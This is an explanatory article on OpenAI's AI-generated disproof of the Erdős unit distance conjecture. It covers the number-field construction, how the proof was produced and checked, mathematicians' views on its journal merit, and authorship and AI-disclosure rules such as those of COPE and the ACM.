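# Publication and authorship of OpenAI's AI-generated unit distance proof

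## How the proof was produced and which texts record it

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, released a mathematical proof that one of its internal AI models had found. The proof refutes the unit distance conjecture, a claim about points in the plane that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Most specialists had believed the conjecture. OpenAI's paper lists the company as its only author. Nine mathematicians from outside OpenAI published a companion paper with a shorter proof and their comments.

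Normally the people who prove a theorem also write it up, sign it and take responsibility for it. Here different parties, some of them not human, did those jobs. That makes it hard to say who the author is, whether a journal could accept the paper, and who deserves credit.

### The conjecture and the theorem

The unit distance problem is to find the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* uses nine points as an example. Spaced one unit apart in a row, they form eight such pairs, and in a three-by-three grid with the same spacing they form twelve. For large n, a row gives n − 1 pairs and a grid about 2n, so both counts grow in proportion to n.

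Erdős did somewhat better in 1946. He kept the square grid but shrank it, so that the unit distance joins points several steps apart instead of neighbours. By choosing the spacing carefully, he obtained n^(1+C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. As n grows, C/log log n tends to zero, but so slowly that the count outgrows every fixed multiple of n. The count still eventually falls below n^1.01, or n to any other fixed power above 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that the maximum is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) tends to zero as n grows.

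The bounds mathematicians could prove were much weaker. Erdős derived an upper bound of order n^(3/2) from the fact that two circles of radius 1 cross in at most two points. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered it to O(n^(4/3)), meaning at most a constant times n^(4/3). No later work has improved that exponent, according to *Erdős unit distance exponent*, an online table of the record bounds.

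OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* raises the lower bound by proving that there is a fixed number δ > 0 such that, for infinitely many n, some set of n points has at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. Because δ does not shrink as n grows, the conjecture is false. The proof gives no value for δ, but Sawin (2026) soon showed in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* that δ = 0.014 works. The exponent of the true maximum is still unknown, and lies between a fixed number slightly above 1 and 4/3, the upper bound from 1984.

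### The proof in outline

Erdős's grid is easiest to understand through the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Each is a point of the square grid, and its squared distance from zero is a² + b². Eight grid steps, such as one across and two up, have squared length 5. Sixteen have squared length 65, which is 5 × 13, and thirty-two have squared length 1105, which is 5 × 13 × 17. Multiplying the squared length by a new prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of steps, because such a prime splits into two Gaussian integer factors, as in 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and a step can use either one. But each new prime also lengthens the steps, so the grid has to grow to contain them, which limits Erdős's count to n^(1+C/log log n).

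Erdős kept the number system and added primes, whereas the model's construction kept a fixed set of primes and enlarged the number system. The number theorist Arul Shankar describes the change this way in the companion paper, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, as does Terence Tao in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on his blog What's new.

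The proof begins by replacing the Gaussian integers with larger systems called number fields. A number field consists of the fractions, some further numbers such as square roots, and everything that arithmetic makes from them. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one element, which is two for a + bi and four for a + bi + c√3 + di√3, an example from the What's new post. The proof uses an infinite sequence of fields whose degrees grow without limit. Each is a field K of degree 2f, formed by adding i to a field L of degree f that contains only real numbers.

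Fields of high degree are usually awkward for this purpose because their whole numbers lie far apart and factorisation into primes breaks down badly. The model avoided this problem by using an infinite class field tower, a sequence of fields, each inside the next, in which a measure of that spread called the root discriminant stays bounded. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich found the criterion for such towers in the 1960s. The tower is infinite if its symmetry group is infinite, and a group of the relevant kind with d generators is infinite if it has at most d²/4 relations. The proof can therefore add relations up to that limit and keep the tower infinite. It adds three for each chosen prime to force that prime to split completely at every level.

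These split primes produce numbers of absolute value 1. For example, dividing the Gaussian integer 2 + i by its conjugate 2 − i gives 3/5 + (4/5)i, which has absolute value 1. In the large field K, each split prime breaks into f conjugate pairs of factors, so t such primes give tf pairs. There are 2^(tf) ways to choose one factor from each pair. Because the primes stay the same as f grows, the denominators of the resulting fractions stay bounded.

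In these fields, however, a "factor" may be an ideal, which need not correspond to an actual number. Ideals fall into classes, and the class number h(K) is the number of classes. The ratio of two choices in the same class does come from an actual number. Some class must contain at least 2^(tf)/h(K) of the choices, and each of these yields a different number of absolute value 1. The class number is at most H^f for some constant H.

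The rest of the argument depends on the inequality γ = t log 2 − log H > 0. Each time f rises by one, the split primes multiply the number of choices by 2^t, while the class number reduces it by at most a factor of H, so 2^t must exceed H. If it does, the field contains at least e^(γf) of the wanted numbers, which grows exponentially with f. If γ were zero or negative, the bound would guarantee nothing useful. OpenAI's paper makes γ positive by building the first field from ℓ auxiliary primes and taking ℓ large enough. The tower then has room for about ℓ²/100 or more split primes, while log H grows only like ℓ log ℓ.

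The remaining step is geometric. An element of K has f complex coordinates, one for each essentially different way of placing K inside the complex numbers. The elements with the permitted denominators form a lattice, which is a regular grid in f complex dimensions. The special numbers, called unit steps here, have absolute value 1 in every coordinate. The construction keeps only the lattice points inside a window, where every coordinate has absolute value at most R. Some unit steps lead out of this window, but for a large fixed R this loss reduces the exponent by at most half. An averaging argument then shows that, for some shifted copy of the lattice, N points inside the window have at least e^(γf/2) × N ordered pairs that differ by a unit step.

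Finally, the proof keeps only the first coordinate of each point. That coordinate is a complex number, so it gives a point in the plane, and together these points form what Scientific American calls a "shadow" of the high-dimensional set. Distinct points stay distinct because their difference is a nonzero element of a field, which has no coordinate equal to zero. Every counted pair is exactly one unit apart in the plane. The number of points n is at most e^(Bf) for a fixed B, so e^(γf/2) is at least n^(γ/(2B)), a fixed power of n. Each level of the tower gives one such set, which is why the theorem holds for infinitely many n.

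There, Sawin, who is also one of the companion paper's nine authors, gives a reason why people may have missed this. Generalising Erdős's grid to any single fixed field gives Erdős's own bound to leading order, so the calculation gives no indication that a higher degree would help.

### From prompt to manuscript

In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics, and said staff had been testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. The paper's "Statement on AI Use" describes most of what happened next.

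| Stage | What happened | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | OpenAI ran the model on a collection of Erdős problems | Humans |
| Prompt | An AI wrote the statement of the problem | AI |
| Solution | The internal model produced a proof | AI |
| Grading | An AI grading pipeline returned high confidence that the proof was correct | AI |
| First examination | OpenAI's researchers and mathematicians studied the proof | Humans |
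| Verification and rewriting | Staff checked and redrafted the proof with AI assistance | Humans with AI |
| Outside checking | External mathematicians, among them number theorists, confirmed the proof | Humans |
| Final manuscript | Human editors prepared the exposition, with references, reorganised proofs and explanations | Humans, as editors |

The paper includes the full prompt. It defines the count of unit distances, asks whether the bound n^(1+O(1/log log n)) holds, and sets out what a complete proof would have to show in either direction. It does not favour either answer or mention number fields. It also rules out partial progress, such as a small improvement on the exponent 4/3, though OpenAI added that this rule does not reflect the mathematical value of such progress. The bound in the prompt is slightly stricter than n^(1+o(1)), so refuting it would not necessarily have refuted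 the looser bound. The model's answer refutes both because its δ is fixed.

OpenAI claims in the statement that the model solved the problem "in a completely automated fashion". The table supports this for the search itself, from the prompt to the graded answer, but people had decided which problems to try. Scientific American reports that the OpenAI team fed the conjecture to the model about two weeks before the announcement. That is compatible with an AI having written the prompt, but OpenAI does not identify the system that wrote it or describe that system's instructions.

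Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reports a broader complaint from Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist and historian of computing at Leiden University. Ochigame said OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its methods, human-written prompts, training data or computing resources. The printed prompt addresses part of this complaint, but neither the paper nor the announcement describes the training data.

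OpenAI's statement gives the automated grading only one line, but the grading limits what the episode can reveal about the model's reliability. According to OpenAI, staff began to examine the solution carefully only after the grader had approved it. The published proof had therefore already passed a filter, though this does not weaken the theorem. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood points out in the companion paper that one success does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

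People at OpenAI were therefore the first to assess the mathematics, followed by outside mathematicians. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, recalls that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI asked for a check of the proof because Litt knew the Golod–Shafarevich construction. Litt was soon convinced. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thought the checking went smoothly partly because the argument takes only a few pages, and suspected that people would have been less willing to check a longer one.

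The last row of the table is the least clear. OpenAI calls the manuscript a "human-edited exposition" of the model's solution and says the references and explanations came afterwards, but it does not say how much of the added text a person wrote and how much an AI drafted for a person to edit.

### The texts

The raw output is the model's final answer to the prompt, before any grading or rewriting. The OpenAI paper reproduces it word for word in about three pages. The argument is complete but compressed. It refers to standard tools by name, such as Chebotarev's theorem and Shafarevich's estimate, but has no bibliography.

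Besides those three pages, the OpenAI paper contains a history of the problem, the prompt, a longer version of the same proof, an appendix of definitions and a list of references. The longer proof follows the raw output closely and adds details. For example, the model bounded the number of points using an unspecified constant, and the longer proof states the constant explicitly.

The companion paper contains a different proof of the same theorem. After reading the model's argument, Sawin saw that a single split prime is enough if one uses high powers of it, and the worked example in Alon and colleagues' paper needs only the prime 101. The exponent in that example exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10^(−38), which is still enough to refute the conjecture. Separate reflections by each of the nine mathematicians follow the proof. Scientific American reported that OpenAI solicited these comments but that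 the mathematicians wrote them without the company's direct involvement.

The model's chain of thought, the working it generated on the way to its answer, ran to hundreds of pages, according to Smithsonian magazine. OpenAI released a version that it calls abridged and the magazine calls a "rewritten summary". The companion paper quotes the remark "Number fields deserve a closer look" from this version, and Shankar draws on the chain of thought to report that the model spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample. If the released text was rewritten, quotations from it may not be the model's exact words, and conclusions about how the model worked rest on weaker evidence than conclusions about what it proved.

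Smithsonian magazine reported that OpenAI had not released the original output, and Scientific American reported that no outside expert had seen it. However, the OpenAI paper includes a final answer labeled as verbatim, which anyone can now read. The magazines may have meant the full chain of thought, which remains private, or they may have been working from an earlier version of the manuscript.

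The companion paper's first footnote defines "AI proof" and "GPT proof" as a single file that the model generated in one go and whose exposition people then refined with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. "The AI's proof" can therefore mean either the raw output or this refined file. By the footnote's definition, Shankar's praise of the proof as "quite well written up" applies to the refined file, so it is not evidence that the model's own three pages would satisfy a reader or an editor.

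OpenAI posted its paper on its website. The companion paper and Sawin's paper are on arXiv, a free online archive where mathematicians and other scientists post their work, usually as preprints, before a journal has accepted it. The archive's moderators screen submissions for subject and basic scholarly form but do not check proofs.

In peer review, a journal editor sends a manuscript to independent specialists, known as referees, who report on whether it is correct, new and important enough to publish. Mathematics editors often ask first for a quick opinion on its importance alone. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers would have recommended the paper for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field, had a human written it. Outside specialists did part of a referee's work on OpenAI's proof by examining the argument and confirming it. But OpenAI picked the specialists,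 and no editor had to decide whether to publish the paper or who could be listed as an author.

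## Whether the result merits a leading journal

Gowers's remark about the *Annals* covers only part of what referees consider. Besides the importance of a result, they judge whether it is correct and new, and whether the paper explains it well enough for others to use. A paper may prove a correct new theorem that interests almost nobody, or a major theorem in a manuscript that needs a year of rewriting.

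The table sorts the remarks in the companion paper by Alon and colleagues. The nine mathematicians who wrote it were not acting as referees, and most commented on only some of these points. A blank means that the person made no clear remark of that kind.

| Commentator | Correctness | Novelty | Importance | Exposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noga Alon | | Surprising answer, clever use of sophisticated tools | Among the best-known open problems in combinatorics | |
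| Thomas Bloom | Calls the original proof valid | Natural but highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's grid | Expects a major impact on discrete geometry | People improved the proof significantly |
| Timothy Gowers | Declines to assess the details | Many of the ideas were already in the literature | Would recommend it to the *Annals* | |
| Daniel Litt | Checked it and was soon convinced | Clever and natural | Exciting in itself, but leaves the wider judgement to others | |
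| Will Sawin | | Explains why people probably missed the idea | Finds obstacles to extending the method | |
| Arul Shankar | | Original and ingenious | | Well written up |
| Jacob Tsimerman | | Nothing very surprising in the end, but hard to set up | Would accept it for any journal | |
| Victor Wang | Found the checking fairly smooth | Increasing degree has precedents in combinatorics | | |
| Melanie Matchett Wood | Warns that AI also claims false proofs | The right experts could have found it | A natural, concrete question | Related work not properly cited |

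Correctness has the firmest support. All nine signed a paper that contains a complete proof of the theorem, so the conjecture is false even if some line of the model's text needs repair. A referee has the narrower job of checking the submitted text, and the evidence for that text is Litt's check and Bloom's statement that the original proof was "completely valid". In June, Hulick (2026) also reported in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* that the result was correct, though she described it as a challenge to how mathematicians check proofs and credit ideas.

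The evidence on exposition is much weaker. Shankar praised a file that people had already refined with Codex, and a referee would normally ask an author to add the citations that Wood says are missing.

### The scope of Gowers's remark

Only Gowers names a particular journal. If a human had written the paper and submitted it to the *Annals*, and an editor had asked him for a quick opinion, he writes, "I would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation."

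Each of those conditions narrows the claim. Gowers supposes a human author, which sets aside the question of whether a journal may accept a machine-written paper. That depends on the journal's rules, not the mathematics. The submission is also hypothetical. The quick opinion matters most, because it concerns only the result's importance. If it is favourable, the paper normally goes to full refereeing before the editors decide.

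Gowers says at the start of his comments that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail. He can judge its importance, because the problem belongs to combinatorics, as does much of his own work. His remark is therefore good evidence that a leading combinatorialist thinks the result important enough for the *Annals*, but it does not show that the number theory is right or commit the *Annals* to anything.

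He was also writing about AI rather than publishing, and used the remark to explain why the solution is a milestone in AI mathematics. He added that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close. Others followed quickly. In August, *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) discussed ten major problems that OpenAI had just announced it had solved. One was in Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that every large enough structure must contain, and Gowers had not necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime.

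Gowers has some ties to OpenAI. He first heard of the unit distance result on a video call with the company's Sébastien Bubeck. In September, Gowers (2026) disclosed in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* that he has contacts in OpenAI's mathematics group. He also said that the company has given him early access to some models and free access to others, but has never paid him.

### Tsimerman, Alon and Litt

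Tsimerman writes that he "would accept it for any journal without hesitation", with no condition that the author be human or that he be giving only a quick opinion. He knows the number theory, and at Boris Alexeev's suggestion he had briefly tried to find a counterexample to the conjecture using number fields, without making progress. He could therefore judge how hard the construction was as well as how important the answer was. However, his verdict is a single sentence in a short reflection, without the detail of a referee's report, and he does not discuss what any particular journal requires.

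Alon argues that the problem is important. He cites a standard book of open problems by Peter Brass, William Moser and János Pach, which describes it as possibly the best-known problem in combinatorial geometry, and he thinks it fair to say that every mathematician in that field has thought about it. He also says it is more than a puzzle because of its close links with number theory and algebraic geometry. He calls the solution "an outstanding achievement" but does not mention journals.

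Litt is more reserved. This is the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he finds exciting in itself, and not just as a sign of what is coming, but the problem is far from his own field, and he leaves it to people who know the area better to judge how interesting it is. He compares the proof to Zeev Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, both short and clever solutions to well-known problems. Both papers appeared in leading journals despite their brevity, Dvir's in the *Journal of the American Mathematical Society* in 2009 and Huang's in the *Annals* in 2019.

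### How hard the proof was

The difficulty of a proof is some guide to how new its ideas are, though journals do not accept papers merely for being difficult. Gowers suggests measuring difficulty by what he calls "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", an idea that came up in discussions with Jacob Loader, Marco dos Santos and Anand Tadipatri. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Gowers replaces the computer with an expert, so the complexity of a proof is the length, in bits, of the shortest set of hints that would let experts reconstruct it.

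This definition has a loophole because an expert without a k-bit hint can try all 2^k strings of that length, so a short hint is never strictly necessary. Gowers therefore suggests a measure such as 2^k + t, where t is the time an expert needs to reconstruct the proof with the hint. A ten-bit hint adds 1,024 to the total and a twenty-bit hint adds more than a million, so the longer hint lowers the total only if it saves more time than the difference. The formula still leaves out the time spent exploring possible sequences of hints, and it gives an astonishing hint the same weight as a routine one of the same length. Gowers thinks further adjustments could fix both problems.

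He then imagines the hints for the unit distance proof as parts of a question on an exercise sheet.

Hint (i) is to look for a counterexample. In a book of standard hints this might take one bit, since the alternative is to look for a proof, but Gowers counts it as more because most experts believed the conjecture. He had thought about the problem a little and never considered disproving it. One reason was a related Erdős problem, which asks how few different distances n points can determine. The points form about n²/2 pairs, so if no distance occurs more than n^(1+o(1)) times, as the conjecture implies, there must be at least n^(1−o(1)) different distances. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had already proved this lower bound, and Gowers took their success as a sign that a proof of the unit distance conjecture would come eventually.

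Information theory measures the surprise of an outcome as log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability someone gave it beforehand. As a hypothetical example, if an expert had put the chance that the conjecture was false at one in sixteen, hint (i) would carry four bits.

Hint (ii) is to generalise the best known construction. Alon and colleagues give this as an instruction so generic that its code would be very short. Gowers thinks it would take an expert a long way. That construction was Erdős's grid, whose points can naturally be seen as Gaussian integers, and an expert who sees this can try other number systems. He thinks this leads quite quickly, with no further hint, to the fields that the model used.

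**Hint (iii)**, which Gowers got from Sawin, is to try number fields of increasing degree while working "with prime ideals of bounded norm", where the norm measures the size of a prime ideal. Gowers thinks this hint would also compress well, because the expert is already working with number fields by then. Sawin expected it to lead to substantial progress but probably not to turn the rest of the proof into an exercise.

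Gowers suspects that the full sequence would be fairly short, even allowing for surprise and some further hints, because many of the necessary ideas were already in the literature. An expert would either know them or need only a hint to look them up. He guesses, though he admits this is wild speculation, that an expert would need quite a bit more help to find Guth and Katz's proof, which the *Annals* published in 2015. Guth and Katz showed that n points determine at least about n/log n different distances, close to the roughly n/√(log n) that Erdős's grid achieves, and the unexpected tools in their proof were later used to solve many other problems.

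Tsimerman's failed attempt is the closest we have to a test of this measure, and it suggests that the three hints leave out a lot. He was already looking for a counterexample and using number fields, so he had hints (i) and (ii). He had also thought of increasing the degree, which is half of hint (iii), but he found it "very scary" and had in mind fields of bounded degree. Even with increasing degree, he would have had to decide how large to make the primes and the window of points, whether to use large products, and how much splitting to require, since more splitting makes the field harder to construct. One brief attempt can't establish how long the sequence of hints must be, but it does support his warning that people are tempted to call a finished proof obvious.

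For Gowers, the comparison was mainly about whether AI was about to overtake mathematicians. He suspects that this proof is easier than Guth and Katz's but would still recommend it for the *Annals*, so his recommendation must rest more on the problem than on the depth of the solution.

### Whether the reservations count against publication

Bloom, who runs erdosproblems.com, asks whether mathematicians have learned something new about a problem from an AI-generated proof. Here he answers with "a moderated yes". The proof shows that constructions from number theory are more useful for such questions than people suspected, and that the number theory can be very deep. But it does not introduce powerful geometric tools or reveal hidden structure, which a proof of the conjecture probably would have done. Bloom was a little less surprised when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and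 less surprised still when he saw that it generalised Erdős's own grid.

The paper may deserve to rank below a hypothetical proof of the conjecture, but that is a weak reason to reject it, because the conjecture is false and no such proof is possible. Erdős offered a prize for the problem, $300 in 1982 and $500 by 1995, and Bloom reports that either a proof or a disproof would have earned it.

The word "counterexample" is also a poor guide to merit. In August Gowers noted that AI had found counterexamples for almost all of the most famous problems it had solved, but he warned that the category is hard to define. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Formally, this refutes the claim that infinitely many odd numbers have no such sum, yet mathematicians call it a theorem, not a counterexample. Gowers does count the unit distance result as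 a counterexample, but the sets of points refute the conjecture only with a proof that infinitely many of them have enough unit distances.

An editor might worry more about how widely the method applies. In the companion paper, Sawin tries to adapt it to the problem of distinct distances and meets a serious obstacle. Each useful prime ideal reduces the number of distances by a factor of only 1 + 1/N, where N is its norm, and this is barely above 1 when N is large. If the construction could use all the primes up to k, the total gain would be about log k for each unit of degree. But making that many primes satisfy the required conditions takes about √(k/log k) auxiliary primes, and the resulting loss grows exponentially in that number and far exceeds the gain. Sawin finds a similar difficulty with unit distances in three dimensions. These obstacles affect the natural approaches and do not rule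 out others. Bloom expects number theorists to examine other open problems in discrete geometry in the coming months.

Wood believes that experts like the nine authors would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier to look for one, and if they had spent as much time on it as the nine spent on the model's solution. She adds that nobody had any particular reason to assemble them or to look.

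Wood's thought experiment gives the experts much of what people had lacked, namely the decision to attempt a disproof and the right mix of specialists. Bloom similarly suggests that people missed the construction because finding it required them to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture despite Erdős's belief in it, persist with other number fields, and know enough class field theory to finish. Nobody can now run Wood's experiment, since the experts know the answer. Even if she is right, a journal that rejected every theorem a well-briefed team could have proved would lose many papers whose main merit is an unexpected connection between fields. Wood calls the argument "a beautiful application of number theory" and does not argue for rejection; her concern is what people conclude about AI.

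She also warns that in many cases it will be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one. This warning matters more to editors, and it is a good reason to insist on full refereeing even after an enthusiastic quick opinion.

### The Fields medallists' statement

So far, the case for a leading journal has rested largely on the problem's fame. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) publishes a statement that challenges this way of judging mathematics. Twenty-five Fields Medal winners, including Tao, issued the statement on 11 September 2026. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett) reported that it appeared a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics.

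The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the main goal, conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight. Mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution, ideally until students could learn it from a textbook. The signatories complain that companies often rush to announce AI solutions before anyone has written them up properly, isolated the new ideas or cited earlier work.

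The statement's argument applies to journals, though it does not propose a policy for them. An editor who gives a paper credit for solving a famous problem is partly relying on the problem's fame instead of judging the insight in the proof. If AI can produce solutions without much insight, the editor has to judge the insight directly, as Bloom did when he asked what mathematicians had learned from the proof. The standard need not be stricter for AI proofs, since a human proof that offered little insight would lose just as much credit.

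By this standard the unit distance result still does fairly well, though the case for the *Annals* is less clear than Gowers suggests. Readers can check the argument for themselves. Wang says that a first or second graduate course in algebraic number theory is enough background for the version in the companion paper. That version also isolates the two main lemmas and relates them to earlier work, and Tao has explained the construction on his blog. But people did this explanatory work after the model had finished the proof. An editor who put understanding first might reasonably prefer the companion paper to OpenAI's, even though OpenAI's contains the original proof.

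Gowers confirms that neither he nor Tsimerman signed. None of the companion paper's other authors is among the 25 initial signatories, but this is weak evidence of their views because those signatories were all Fields medallists. Others could add their names later, and Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) put the total at more than 7,000 by 18 September.

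Gowers, who won the medal in 1998, agrees with much of the statement but not with the sentence about proxies. He argues that some mathematicians seek understanding so that they can solve problems, while others solve problems so that they can understand things. He values both and does not want to tell either group that its temperament is wrong. He thinks the answer to an 80-year-old question can merit publication for its own sake. Cohn (2026) takes the opposite side in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, arguing that answers can be useful but are not the main value of academic mathematics, partly because people who lack understanding cannot work out what to ask.

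Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, one of the two respondents published by Proofs and Prompts, replies that ideas of understanding and valid proof have changed before. His examples include computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. That defence may matter for longer AI proofs, but it is hardly needed for the unit distance proof, because specialists can read all of it.

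Some mathematicians want to change what earns credit. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that departments should stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability. An *Annals* paper would then count for less in hiring. The introduction to Braverman's *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026) reports that FOCS, one of the two premier conferences in theoretical computer science, is surveying researchers about how it should adapt. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes that a new and compelling "motivated explanation" should earn academic credit similar to what a proof of an open problem has earned in the past. If journals adopted that proposal, Sawin's explanation of why the natural generalisation gives no hint of the answer might earn credit separately from the theorem.

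## Whether journal rules allow the model's own write-up

Gowers made his recommendation on the assumption that a human had written the paper. Some people went further in 2026 and claimed that journals would not accept the model's own write-up. That claim could be based on an actual rejection or only on someone's reading of journals' general rules.

### Where the claim of a refusal comes from

There appears to be no first-hand account of a refusal, whether from OpenAI, the nine mathematicians or a journal. However, several comments made after the release are easy to mistake for one.

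Gowers did not discuss what the *Annals* would do with a machine-written paper. The day after the announcement, Scientific American reported that the result would merit a top journal "even if it were performed by humans alone". The article's subheading called it the first AI proof that the field's top journal would probably publish if humans had done all the work. Both statements were about the quality of the result and do not imply that the journal would refuse the proof because an AI had found it. The article mentions neither a submission nor a refusal.

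*Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, discussed publishing rules a week after the release. According to the post, most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers and does not accept AI tools as authors. The post still treats publication as possible and recommends that OpenAI, if it wanted to publish, list everyone who worked on the model and name at least one corresponding author to deal with the journal and handle the legal side.

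*Quick clarification on authorship*, a post on the Silicon Reckoner newsletter, comes closest to predicting that a journal would refuse the model's own write-up. It responds to OpenAI's later announcement of ten further results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The post quotes the authorship criteria of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes computer science journals, and concludes that OpenAI would have to identify human authors to publish any of the ten with the ACM. This is an inference from a written policy, and it concerns a computing publisher and papers other than the unit distance proof.

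The claim of a refusal therefore seems to rest on general policy. Both posts are also about the names on the paper, and neither gives any reason to think a journal would refuse a proof because a model wrote the text.

### What COPE and the ACM require

In its AI policy, a journal has to decide who can be an author, how much of the text an AI may write, and what authors must disclose. These decisions are separate, so a journal could refuse to list ChatGPT as an author and still publish pages it had drafted, as long as people signed the paper and explained how they had produced it.

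*Authorship in the AI Age* quotes COPE's position that AI tools cannot be authors because they "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". COPE adds that AI tools are not legal entities, so they cannot manage copyright and licence agreements or declare whether they have conflicts of interest.

These reasons exclude the model, but they do not obviously exclude OpenAI. As a legal entity, a company can declare a financial interest in a result that advertises its product, sign a licence and undertake to correct errors. The OpenAI paper names the company as author, not the model, so it does not break COPE's rule against AI authors. A journal might still insist on named people, but it would need a different rule to justify that.

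COPE's reasons do not rule out AI-written text either, because they concern who takes responsibility for a manuscript, and a person can take responsibility for text that a model wrote.

Most publishers follow COPE, but the *Annals*, the American Mathematical Society, Springer Nature, Elsevier and arXiv each issue their own instructions to authors, any of which can be stricter. COPE's position is a reasonable guide to how a journal would treat a model listed as an author, but a much poorer guide to how much machine-written text it would accept or how detailed a disclosure it would want.

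*Quick clarification on authorship* quotes the ACM's more explicit criteria, which require every author to be "an identifiable human being". An author may use a pen name but must give the ACM accurate contact details, so that someone is always accountable. The ACM also "does not currently permit collective authorship". An ACM journal would therefore have to reject both the model and the company as authors, whereas COPE's rule excludes only the model.

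Besides being human, an ACM author must have made "substantial and demonstrable intellectual contributions" to some components of the work and must take full responsibility for all of its content. The ACM's examples of a contribution are helping with the conception, design and analysis of a study and helping to draft or revise the manuscript.

Everyone who meets the criteria should be listed as an author, which prevents an organisation from choosing a convenient person to sign. The ACM treats it as a violation to list someone who contributed too little (a guest author) or to leave out someone who contributed enough (a ghost author). People who helped but do not qualify as authors can be named in the acknowledgements, preferably with a role from CRediT, a standard list of the ways people contribute to research.

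The ACM "embraces" technologies that could make research more productive and help with writing, but it prohibits AI authorship. A mathematician who had a model draft part of a paper could presumably still qualify as its author if they contributed enough and took responsibility for the whole text.

The ACM criteria don't bind mathematics journals. They would matter if OpenAI chose an ACM journal, which is conceivable because discrete geometry overlaps with theoretical computer science. They are also precise enough to be a useful test of the texts in this case.

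### The duty to disclose

Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI and mathematics. According to Leiden University's summary (2026), researchers should clearly disclose which AI tools, prompts and methods they have used, and should treat AI as a tool, not an author. This is a professional norm that journals are free to ignore. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, similarly argues that scientists must accurately disclose the agents' contributions, oversee their work and answer for the results.

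It is less clear how much detail an author should give. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026), by a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues that journals and conferences urgently need to require detailed disclosure, and that researchers should treat it as an integral part of research instead of an extra chore. This call for a requirement suggests that detailed disclosure was not yet generally mandatory when the paper was published at the end of October.

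His own essay discloses that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples of other uses of computers in mathematics, search for legal precedents, recall words that he knew only by their definitions, and help with the bibliography. He adds that all of the writing is human. If he had said only that he "used AI", readers could not have told whether the model had supplied a forgotten word or the whole argument. In a mathematical paper, the same statement could mean that the model helped with the English or that it discovered the proof.

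In *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), De Bie, a professor at Ghent University, set out to learn how many mathematicians already use generative AI in their research and how they disclose it. He opened every new submission in two arXiv categories, classical analysis and representation theory, from 14 to 18 September, and recorded any AI statement it contained. He also wanted to write politely to some of the authors about their responsibility to report their methods properly. Counting statements alone doesn't show how many mathematicians use AI, because some may use it without mentioning it.

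### Applying the rules to the three texts

The raw output, the OpenAI paper and the companion paper face different obstacles. The table lists what each would probably need before a journal could consider it.

| Text | Author line | Prose | Likely changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | Names nobody | The model wrote all of it | Accountable human authors, a bibliography, a fuller explanation and a disclosure statement |
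| OpenAI paper | Names only the company | People edited it, but an AI may have drafted some of it | Named people if the journal requires them, a corresponding author, a declaration of interests and a more exact disclosure |
| Companion paper | Names nine people | No clear obstacle | A single statement on AI use, and perhaps the removal of the personal reflections |

The simplest remedy would be for someone at OpenAI to put their name on the model's raw three-page output. This might work at a journal whose only rule was that AI tools cannot be authors. The person would take responsibility for the proof and disclose that the model had written every word. The remaining problems would be ones an editor might raise about a human manuscript, mainly that the write-up is very compressed and has no bibliography.

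Publishing the model's own write-up would be harder under the ACM criteria. Someone who had only copied out the answer would be a guest author. The staff who chose the problems and checked the proof have a better claim to authorship, because the ACM counts conception and analysis as contributions. But the ACM also mentions drafting or revising, and nobody has revised a verbatim output. If OpenAI's staff revised it to qualify, they would no longer be submitting the model's own write-up. An ACM journal could therefore refuse the raw output, even without a rule against machine-written prose, because nobody could qualify as its author.

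The file that Alon and colleagues call the "AI proof" is an intermediate case, because people had already refined its exposition with Codex. Those people helped revise it if telling a coding agent how to rewrite a passage counts as revision. The ACM's criteria do not directly settle whether it does, but the ACM is open to writing tools, so it might count this as revision.

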